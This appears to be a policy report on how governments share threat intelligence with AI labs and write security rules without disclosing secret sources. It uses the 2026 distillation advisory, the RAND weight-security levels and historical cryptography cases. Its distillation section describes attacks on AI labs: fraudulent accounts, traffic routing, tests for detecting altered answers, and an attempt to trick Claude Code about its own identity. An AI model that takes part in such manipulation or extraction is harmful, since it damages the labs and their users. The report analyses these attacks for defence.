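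Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the obvious test, and the public evidence is mixed. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in April despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In June, just after its dispute with the administration over export controls, Anthropic promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence reports and agreed to join the new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. Both promises concern what the company gives to the government. There is no public record of an agency withholding a warning from Anthropic because of these disputes, but there probably wouldn't be one even if it had happened, because an annoyed official can just call the company less often.

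### The distillation advisory of September 2026

The joint advisory on Chinese distillation is the fullest example so far of American agencies sharing what they know about threats to AI labs in a form every lab can read. It names the six companies and lists which American models each one copied from, roughly when, and for what purpose. NSA, CISA and FBI officials wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. The Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) noted that the advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations.

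The warning signs in the U.S. agencies' warning about distillation are mainly patterns of behaviour. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice from the water industry's information-sharing centre, highlights fake accounts, hidden origins and abnormal use. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds details such as groups of accounts with similar payment information and new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. These signs stay useful longer than network addresses, which a distiller can change in minutes, because training a model on a rival's answers requires asking a great many questions.

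The agencies' advisory shows much less of the evidence. The agencies cite DeepSeek's own technical report to challenge the company's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million. They also allege that the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated them.

Some of the advisory's most specific details had already come from the labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed distillation attacks in February 2026. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The three agencies' advisory includes the same 24-hour switch,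 so this part of the warning repeated Anthropic's own evidence. A smaller lab that had not been following the subject would have learned more.

Other details are harder to explain from any one lab's records. The agencies describe central systems that route requests across several providers, switch automatically when one route fails, and choose routes partly by cost. They also describe tests that the Chinese companies run to detect whether a lab is feeding them worse answers. A lab can see the questions that reach its servers but not the software that routed them. The agencies might have learned about that software from a reseller, a former employee, published code, several labs' pooled logs, or spying. The public can't tell which, but engineers at the six companies know which of these details had never been shared outside their companies.

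Leaving out the evidence also makes mistakes hard to resolve. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released that model on 29 September 2025, after the stated period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong. A lab that wants to search its logs for the same accounts needs to know which is true. The missing evidence also makes denial easier for China's foreign ministry, which called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

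The agencies wanted labs to keep suspected distillers from knowing that their answers had been altered, but distillers can read the published advice too. Any who were already testing for altered answers learned little from it. Honest customers who use a model heavily may have learned more because, as SecureWorld points out, they now have reason to wonder whether a lab has downgraded them by mistake. A private briefing would have avoided this, but it would have reached fewer labs and none of the cloud companies and resellers that also carry the traffic.

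Comparing evidence across companies, as the agencies also advised, matters because a distiller who spreads requests among several companies may look normal to each. According to SecureWorld, the agencies did not say who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, partly fills this gap. The 2015 act might protect them from antitrust claims, but its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. Distillers who use fake identities and get round technical blocks arguably go beyond breaking those terms. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should "absolutely" add distillation. Until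 it does, a lab that finds one payment card behind 200 suspicious accounts has to consult its lawyers before asking a competitor whether it has seen the same card.

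## How a rule can guard against a threat it does not describe

A security baseline can protect even labs that receive no intelligence through a tearline or a briefing, because people can follow an instruction without knowing what prompted it. The officials who write the baseline have to decide how much of the threat its wording should reveal.

Suppose a human source in a foreign intelligence service reports that the service is recruiting technicians at data-centre maintenance firms, whose staff replace failed disks and repair cooling systems. A recruited technician could attach a spying device to a server or walk out with a disk. Only a dozen officers know about the plan, so publishing it could get the source killed. The government could still turn the report into a rule for AI labs in at least seven ways:

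| Form of rule | How it might read (invented) |
|---|---|
| A stated attacker | Labs must be able to stop a foreign service that has recruited one employee of a supplier. |
| Protection against a whole class of weakness | Nobody from an outside firm may be alone with a machine that holds model weights. |
| A specific measure with no reason | Labs must vet every technician from a data-centre maintenance firm. |
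| A bundle | Labs must carry out the following 40 measures. (Number 23 is vetting maintenance technicians.) |
| A measure with a public reason | Labs must vet maintenance technicians, because published studies identify suppliers as a route for theft. |
| A classified annex | Labs must vet suppliers' staff in proportion to the threat. (The annex names maintenance firms.) |
| An attack test | Labs must pass a yearly test in which government staff try to reach the weights. |

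### Stating what the attacker can do

A rule can describe the attacker that a company must withstand and let the company choose its defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has used such descriptions since 1979. It calls these requirements "performance-based", because each plant designs its own defence and the commission reviews the plan.

The main public example for AI labs is RAND's 2024 study of model weights. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

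| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker | Independent layers of defence at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | Not specified |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | Not specified |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal gang or disgruntled employee | Two |
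| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | Foreign intelligence agency | Four |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Leading state, on one of its top priorities | Eight |

A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that someone could plausibly claim such a system would stop most OC5 operations.

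With these categories, a government could write a short rule, such as "protect your weights against OC4". Officials could use secret intelligence to choose the category and publish only its number. A foreign service would learn that U.S. officials expected a serious attempt, but not which plan or person had led them to expect it.

The lab could then choose defences to suit its own buildings and staff. But it would need people who know how intelligence agencies work, and it would have trouble proving that it could withstand an attack nobody had made. RAND lists measures for each level but warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A government that wanted to enforce the short rule would have to add its own tests.

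RAND built the framework from published material and interviews. The researchers looked for public evidence that attackers had used each method of theft. When they found none, they kept a method if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. Six of the 32 people they interviewed were government security specialists. So the study drew a little on knowledge that was not public, without publishing the incidents behind it. Officials setting a baseline would do much the same.

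The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where attackers scored above 1 on the method that the defence blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that prepared only for criminals could reasonably ignore them.

Expert opinion is a weak basis for requirements at the highest security levels. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer. If a government simply ordered labs to reach SL4, the labs and their auditors would be left with these disagreements.

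*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft attempt to derive specific measures for SL5 from RAND's description of an OC5 attacker. A lab would keep its weights on a network with no outside connections, run only approved code there, and physically limit how fast data can leave. The contributors included the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and Rob Joyce, who had by then left the NSA.

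The draft shows how much a public description of an attacker can help a lab, and where that help ends. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough at this level without government help. A lab can check a maintenance technician's references and criminal record, for example, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files to see whether they mention a stranger who has befriended him.

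### Ordering a measure without giving the reason

A rule against a class of flaws doesn't single out any one of them. In June 2025 the NSA and CISA published joint advice on memory-safe programming languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive protection against memory errors. In older languages such as C, a programmer's mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and an attacker may be able to use that to run commands. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes.

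NSA's *Software Memory Safety* recommends memory-safe programming languages and cites Microsoft's finding that memory errors caused 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018. Because these errors are so common, the advice gives a foreign reader almost no help in guessing which flaws the NSA holds, even if most of them are memory errors. A lab can follow the advice in its new code without knowing anything more. But the agencies admit that switching languages is not always possible with older systems and other companies' code, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*. A lab can't rewrite its chip supplier's drivers, for example.

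A specific order is faster and usually cheaper. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, set up a catalogue of individual flaws that the agencies must fix. CISA adds a flaw when it has "reliable evidence" that attackers are using it. An administrator can install the patch the same day without knowing who the attackers are or how CISA found out. SecurityWeek reports that the evidence comes from security companies, researchers, partners and CISA's own searches, so attackers who see a flaw they use in the catalogue can't easily tell who noticed them.

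This works because each flaw in the catalogue already has a public identifier and a known remedy. An equally specific order about a secret zero-day would reveal the flaw, and an unexplained order about maintenance technicians would reveal nearly as much. The labs also wouldn't know whether to ask the technicians about debts, foreign travel or new friends.

Officials can make the order less conspicuous by including it in a longer list of measures. A measure about maintenance technicians looks routine among 40 sensible ones. The nuclear regulator did something similar after 2001, when it published the general kinds of measures it had ordered, such as more patrols, but protected the specifics (NRC, *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, 2009). But a long list hides little if the other 39 measures were in last year's edition, because anyone can compare the two editions.

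The lab has to pay for all 40 measures and doesn't know which one matters most. If it works through them in random order and has completed 35 when the spies arrive, there is a one in eight chance that it hasn't yet vetted the technicians.

### Public reasons, secret annexes and attack tests

Officials could easily justify the maintenance rule from public evidence, without mentioning the source. RAND's description of SL3 already includes securing a lab's whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2025 thought that recruiting or manipulating people was highly feasible for attackers at every level. They were considering the theft of ideas, but a bribed technician is a threat to weights too.

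The lab can check and dispute a public reason, which also gives the foreign service an innocent explanation for the rule. However, published studies support a general precaution. A lab that knows only the public reason might sensibly leave the vetting until next year's budget, even though the secret report is about something happening now.

A classified annex can convey the urgency to people cleared to read it. The rule for nuclear plants publicly describes kinds of attack but keeps details such as the attackers' weapons in separate documents. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), those details come largely from intelligence, and only people with clearance and a need to know may see them. A cleared security chief at an AI lab could learn from such an annex that maintenance firms should be the first priority. A lab with no cleared staff would have only the public text, which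 in this example contains almost no information. Each additional reader of the annex also makes a leak more likely.

An attack test can check a lab's defenses without describing the threat. A government team tries to break in, and officials tell the lab only whether it passed. If the lab fails, it has to pay someone to find out why. A pass shows only that one team could not break in on one occasion.

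If the team uses a zero-day that the government is keeping secret, the lab's logs may record it. Even a result of only "fail" can help the lab find the flaw if it can ask for more tests. Suppose the lab has 100 components and the team can get in only through a flaw in one of them. The lab could identify that component in seven tests by isolating half the remaining candidates before each test.

Officials could avoid most of this by giving the team an ordinary employee's account and seeing how far it gets. This test would show whether the lab can contain an intruder, and the team wouldn't need a secret exploit to get in. For the maintenance case, the team could start with a technician's badge instead.

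### What the foreign service learns from the rule

Officers of the foreign service will presumably read the baseline and wonder whether one of their own people prompted it. Suppose they had put the chance that someone has betrayed the plan at 5 percent before reading it. They then see a narrow rule that singles out technicians from data-centre maintenance firms. They think the US government would be 90 percent likely to issue that rule if it knew about the plan, and 2 percent likely if it didn't.

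Suppose 1,000 services are in the same position, and someone has betrayed the plan in 50 of them. Of those 50, 45 see the narrow rule. Of the 950 with no traitor, 19 see it anyway. So 45 of the 64 services that see the rule have a traitor, or about 70 percent. That would justify investigating all twelve officers who knew the plan.

Now suppose the government issues a broad rule that covers everyone from an outside firm who can enter a lab's buildings or use its systems. The officers think this rule is also 90 percent likely if the government knows about the plan, but 50 percent likely if it doesn't, because suppliers are an obvious risk. This time 45 services with a traitor see the rule, and so do 475 without one. The chance of a traitor is 45 out of 520, or about 9 percent. The officers are a little more suspicious than before, but probably not enough to start questioning colleagues.

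Bayes' rule gives the officers' updated estimate as p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b), where p is their initial estimate that the plan is compromised, a is the chance that the government issues the rule if the plan is compromised, and b is the chance that it issues the rule if the plan isn't. Both rules have the same a, so the difference between 70 percent and 9 percent comes entirely from b. A bundle and a public reason both protect the source by making it more believable that the government would have issued the rule anyway.

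A rule doesn't have to be very broad to do this. If the officers would investigate only when their estimate passed 25 percent, any rule with a b of at least 15 percent would keep the estimate below that threshold. A rule covering outside workers who enter the machine rooms might have a b of 20 percent, which would leave the estimate at 19 percent.

These probabilities are guesses, and a real service's guesses could be worse for the source. If the officers had started at 20 percent, perhaps because an earlier operation had failed, the broad rule would take them to 31 percent and the narrow one to 92 percent. Timing also matters, because a broad rule is fairly likely to appear at some point in a year but much less likely to appear in the week after the officers approved the plan. Publishing changes on a fixed date each year would help.

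The clues also accumulate. Suppose the government issued five broad rules over several years, each of which happened to block a different secret plan of the same service. If the officers treated these as independent clues, their estimate would rise from 5 percent to about 50 percent. An agency that relies heavily on one source therefore can't treat each new rule as a separate decision.

### Who pays for the disguise

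Hiding the source costs money, and under a baseline the lab pays most of the cost. Suppose vetting costs $1,000 a person and a lab deals with 3,000 outside workers. Of these, 600 enter its machine rooms, including 200 maintenance technicians.

| Whom the lab must vet (invented) | Chance of the rule without the secret report | Service's estimate after seeing it | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
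| 200 maintenance technicians | 2% | 70% | $200,000 |
| 600 outside workers who enter machine rooms | 20% | 19% | $600,000 |
| All 3,000 outside workers | 50% | 9% | $3 million |

Moving from the narrow rule to the machine-room rule costs an extra $400,000 and lowers the service's estimate by 51 percentage points. Moving to the broadest rule costs another $2.4 million and lowers the estimate by only ten more points. The machine-room rule looks like the best of the three unless the source is exceptionally valuable or the service is already suspicious.

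An agency that doesn't pay for the vetting has little reason to do this calculation. It gets the full benefit of the last ten points, so it will tend to ask for the broadest rule. If the government paid the difference between the narrow and the broad rule, officials would have to ask whether the extra secrecy was worth $2.8 million per lab.

A broader rule also takes longer to carry out. If the lab can vet 1,000 people a year, it can finish vetting the technicians in about ten weeks under the narrow rule. Under the broadest rule, if it vets people in random order, it will reach only a third of them in the first year, and the person the foreign service has recruited may be among the rest. The lab might also spend most of its effort on outside programmers, who seem more dangerous than someone who repairs cooling systems.

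Some of the money does improve security, though. A foreign service that sees labs vetting technicians could recruit a cleaner instead, and the broadest rule covers cleaners. It also covers plots by other services that no source has reported. The value of this wider coverage depends on how easily the spies can switch targets. If they can switch within weeks, the narrow rule is a poor choice even before considering the risk to the source.

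The best solution may be to separate the urgent warning from the lasting rule. Officials could privately ask the most exposed labs to start their vetting with the machine rooms, and put the machine-room rule in the next scheduled edition of the baseline with a public reason. The labs would vet the right people early, and the service would see only a document it had expected. But this works only if the labs have someone officials trust with the request and start without drawing attention.

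### Can a lab improve a rule it doesn't understand?

A lab that doesn't know the purpose of a rule can't tell whether its cost is reasonable. The $3 million for vetting might be well spent if spies work in the maintenance firms, or wasted if an official merely copied the idea from another industry. The lab also can't suggest something better. If its engineers knew that the rule was meant to stop technicians from removing disks, they might propose locked racks and an alarm on every drive, which could be cheaper than vetting and would also stop a technician who had passed it.

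Rules like this may also stay in force after the threat has gone. If the foreign service gives up on maintenance firms after two years, the labs won't know, and officials may hesitate to cancel the rule because cancelling it would be another clue.

Nuclear companies also complained that the rule's public text was so broad that the commission could change the secret details, and therefore the defences plants needed, without proper input from the companies. The commission replied that the public text contained every binding requirement and that publishing the details would help attackers. It had already shown drafts of the secret documents to representatives of the industry's trade association who had security clearance.

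Companies that can see the details of a threat description may still not understand them. When NRC (2022) revised its guidance on applying the threat description, it said it had learned from inspections, mock attacks and enforcement work where more clarity or technical information was needed. The companies using that guidance had decades of experience with such rules, and AI labs would start with much less.

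Officials could answer much of the objection by stating the result they want. A rule such as "No outside worker may be able to remove or alter a disk unnoticed" reveals less about the threat than an order about maintenance firms, and it lets the lab choose between vetting, escorts and locked racks. The lab still can't judge how likely an attack is, but it can compare the costs of different ways to stop one. The rule has to be exact enough to test, which is easier when it concerns disks than when it concerns something like loyalty.

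A security-cleared representative of the labs could check whether a rule was proportionate to the secret evidence, and tell the labs only that it was. The labs would have to trust that person's judgement. Officials could also deal with outdated rules by giving every rule an expiry date, so that it would be routine for a rule to lapse after three years. Renewing a rule would then reveal more than letting it lapse, so officials would need to renew a fair number for ordinary reasons.

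None of this gives a lab as much as a full explanation would. Officials should find a public reason that justifies the cost of expensive measures that would change how researchers work, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights, or pay for those measures. Cheap measures, such as locking a cabinet, need less justification, and a lab can take them without seeing an intelligence report.

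### False assurance

A baseline can also mislead labs by leaving something out. Suppose the CIA keeps its firewall flaw secret, and the baseline tells labs to install every firewall update promptly. A lab could do so, pass its audit and still rely on a firewall that the government knows how to get through. The instruction is good advice because updates close other flaws, but it can lead to harm if the lab takes the audit as proof that the firewall is sound and spends less on protecting the machines behind it.

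The main reply is that a good baseline should never have let the lab rely on the firewall. RAND tells labs at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access, because they may be insiders or have zero-days. It therefore asks for independent layers of defence, so that the others keep working if one fails. At SL4 it asks for four layers, because states may have many zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

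A simple calculation shows why layers help. Suppose each layer stops an attacker four times out of five, independently of the others:

| Layers | Chance of theft if all layers work | Chance if one has a flaw the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.8% |

The secret flaw makes theft five times as likely in every row. But a lab with four layers, one of them flawed, is still safer than a lab with two sound layers. The government can require four layers without revealing that it knows of a flaw, and it can require them even if it knows of none.

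The NSA follows this reasoning when it lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Threat Prevention* requires two independent layers of encryption, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one product still can't read the data. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to do the same on links between their sites, using two encryption devices from different suppliers. A foreign reader learns only that the NSA doesn't completely trust any single product, which is already well known.

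Layers protect less when they share a component. If all four depend on servers with the same management firmware, one flaw in that firmware might defeat them together. An attacker with many zero-days might also have one for each of several layers. If the attacker knows of flaws in two of the four, the chance of theft in the example rises to 4 percent, and with flaws in three it rises to 20 percent. The government may know that such a combination exists in the equipment most labs use, but the labs would not learn this from a public rule about layers.

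Besides recommending layers, the government shouldn't require or recommend a particular product while keeping a flaw in it secret, since that would steer labs towards the flaw. Removing the product from a list later would be a clue, so a baseline should describe what a firewall must do and let the lab choose the make. Every edition could also include the same notice that the government may know of ways into systems that comply. The notice would reveal nothing about any particular flaw because it would never change, and it would give a lab's board less excuse for treating a passed audit as a guarantee.

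A notice can't help with decisions that depend on a specific answer. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several encryption devices in a row would protect a long-distance link from a leading state. If not, labs would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The NSA may know more about this than anyone who worked on the draft. If it says nothing, labs might trust links that the agency knows how to break, or give up a valuable way of training models to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

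## Cases in which a government set a security rule and withheld the reason

American officials have several times told people to use, replace or remove a security product without fully explaining why. In the five cases here, at least part of the reason came out later, through academic research, leaks or the companies involved. Four cases concern encryption, which the NSA has long understood better than most outsiders, and one concerns antivirus software.

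### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, requested proposals for a standard way to encrypt the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, the NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Federal agencies had to use DES when they encrypted sensitive unclassified data. Banks had more choice, but many adopted it too.

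DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits over 16 rounds. In each round it mixes half the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes (substitution boxes). Each table takes in six bits and puts out four. The first, for example, turns 000000 into 1110. Everything else in DES only moves bits around or adds them together. Without the S-boxes, the cipher would be a set of linear equations, and an attacker with one or two blocks of text and their encrypted versions could solve them for the key. A designer who chose the tables badly, or maliciously, could therefore make the cipher easy to break without any visible sign.

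The government published all 512 numbers in the DES tables, called S-boxes, but not the rules IBM had used to choose them. Some academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables. They also objected that the key had only 56 bits, when an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about a day. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, although it had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes.

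The explanation for the S-boxes took much longer. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the victim's system encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks for differences that appear in the output more often than they would by chance. The technique worked very well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES. Their best attack on the full cipher needed 2^47 chosen blocks, more than a million gigabytes of text. They also found that even small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker.

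Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), explained the secrecy around it in the IBM Journal of Research and Development in 1994. IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the DES S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed the technique, which worked on many ciphers. Coppersmith wrote that publishing them "would weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries". The secrecy allowed the NSA to keep the attack for use against foreign ciphers while everyone who used DES was protected from it.

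According to an internal NSA history that the agency later declassified, the NSA helped IBM strengthen the Data Encryption Standard (DES) against every attack except brute force, which means trying every key. It also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to search than IBM's 64-bit version. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

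The critics were therefore right that the key was too short, but wrong about the S-boxes. Anyone could do the arithmetic on key length, but judging the S-boxes required knowledge that IBM and the NSA kept secret. That knowledge was itself incomplete, since the S-boxes were weaker against linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

### The replacement of SHA

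The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which NIST published as a federal standard in 1993. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint (160 bits for SHA), and people sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

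In 1994 NIST announced that the NSA had found a flaw in the Secure Hash Algorithm. NIST issued a corrected version, SHA-1, in April 1995, and agencies that relied on the standard had to switch. The correction was a small one that rotates the bits by one place in the step that expands a message across the algorithm's 80 rounds. Neither agency described the flaw or the attack it allowed. They probably wanted to avoid helping forgers, and the method might also have worked on other hash functions.

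Some cryptographers wondered whether the change was an improvement, since they had only the NSA's assurance. But it was easy to make, and anyone could compare the two versions to see which step the NSA was worried about. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that would find a collision in the original SHA in about 2^61 steps. A sound function of that size should need 2^80, about half a million times as many. Their method gave no advantage against SHA-1, which they took as strong evidence that the change had made the function more secure. It isn't public whether the NSA had found the same attack.

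The NSA's silence thus gave users at least three years to switch before anyone published an attack. The correction pointed to the flaw, as a patch does, but in the 1990s few people outside government had the skill to work backwards from it. SHA-1 later failed too, with Chinese researchers finding a theoretical attack in 2005 and a team from Google and a Dutch research institute producing a real collision in 2017.

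### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved methods of generating random numbers. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which The New York Times later reported the NSA had deliberately weakened. Companies did not have to use this method, but a company that built it into a product and wanted government certification for it had to use two constants that the standard supplied without explaining where they came from.

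Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The Dual_EC generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses the two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by s to make its output and P by s to make its next secret number.

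Suppose whoever picked the constants chose a number d and then set P = dQ. That person can multiply an output, sQ, by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives the next secret number and all the generator's later output. The generator throws away 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

The public evidence supports some claims about the NSA's part in this much better than others:

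| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whoever picked the constants could have kept d | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this in 2007 |
| The NSA supplied the constants | NIST's own records confirm it |
| The NSA rejected a way of picking them that would have ruled out a known d | A contractor working on the draft wrote in a 2004 email that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" |
| The NSA kept d | Inference. The New York Times cited NSA memos that Snowden had leaked, but did not publish them |
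| The NSA used d to read messages | Unknown |

Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse anyone, but their demonstration led many cryptographers to advise against using Dual_EC. NIST kept it in the standard for another six years. RSA Security kept it as the default in a widely used toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to put it there. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called it "regrettable" that the agency had not dropped its support after 2007, but he did not say whether the agency had kept d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output.

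Other people could exploit the same design. In December 2015 the firewall maker Juniper revealed that someone had secretly altered its software. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own value of Q. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced that value in 2012, which would let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

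The episode made people less willing to accept the NSA's advice even when they could find nothing wrong with it. An outside panel told NIST in 2014 that it needed enough of its own cryptographers to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other friendly countries were resisting two new NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, at the international standards body ISO. ISO rejected both in 2018, although nobody had published a serious flaw in either.

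### The removal of Kaspersky software

On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove any products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from their systems. Agencies had to find the products within 30 days, plan the removal within 60 and begin it within 90. The order did not apply to companies or to the military.

The department gave reasons that anyone could check. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and send copies to its maker. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law allowed the intelligence services to demand the company's help. The department did not publicly claim that Kaspersky had spied on anyone. The risk it described had existed for years, so readers could reasonably suspect that officials had learned something new.

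On 10 October, 27 days after the order against Kaspersky, The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had broken into the company's network and watched Russian government hackers use its software to search the world's computers for American secrets. According to the Times, the Israelis told the NSA, which led to the order. The Washington Post reported that the Israelis had found NSA hacking tools on the network. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. It said its software had automatically copied some NSA tools from a home computer in 2014 while looking for malicious programs, and that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete them. The American government has not published its evidence, and the press accounts do not establish whether the company helped the Russian hackers or was another of their victims.

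Israel probably lost little access because of the leak, since Kaspersky had already found intruders in its network in 2015 and announced it. But the Dutch reaction to the Cozy Bear leaks shows that officials still had reason to keep an ally's role out of the order.

Agencies complied without much trouble. An official told Congress in November 2017 that only about 15 percent of them had found any Kaspersky software, and other antivirus products were easy to buy. The American retailer Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky's products a few days before the order. Germany's cybersecurity agency said in October 2017 that it had no evidence against the company, and it did not warn Germans against using Kaspersky's products until March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, which extended the restriction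 to private buyers.

### The notice of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. In this case, the secret information came from AI companies rather than spies. It concerned weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found and reported.

The notice, which Design & Reuse reposted in full as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, addresses only the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. When the NSA first announced its post-quantum requirements for these systems, it defined them as networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work (NSA, 2022). The notice is advisory, but the requirements are compulsory. New purchases for national security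 systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. A bank can ignore the notice, and so can an AI lab, except in products it sells for use on those networks.

The NSA asked operators to list all the encryption they use, assess the risks and replace equipment they cannot update. It did not identify the companies or the affected algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance in a two-sentence statement (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

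Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained a little more. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

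Experts immediately tried to work out which algorithms were weak. In its detailed advisory, the NSA tells operators to look particularly for methods outside its approved lists, including "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521". That covers the smaller, 256-bit curves that protect much of the web. Within hours, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that these curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Other engineers took this seriously because he maintains a respected encryption library.

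Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the same list implies. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys (RSA is an older type of encryption), so he would expect those choices with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

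Valsorda and Hurst disagreed about how likely officials were to write the rule anyway, which also determines how much a rule reveals to a foreign service. Suppose a reader starts with a one-in-three chance that the 256-bit curves are the weak ones, and is sure the NSA would publish this list if they were. If the NSA would otherwise have published it only one time in ten, the reader's estimate rises to 83 percent. If the NSA would have published it regardless, the estimate stays at 33 percent. Hurst's view had some support because the campaign was already under way. An executive order in June had set new deadlines for federal agencies, and NSA (2026) had announced further measures under it on 1 October.

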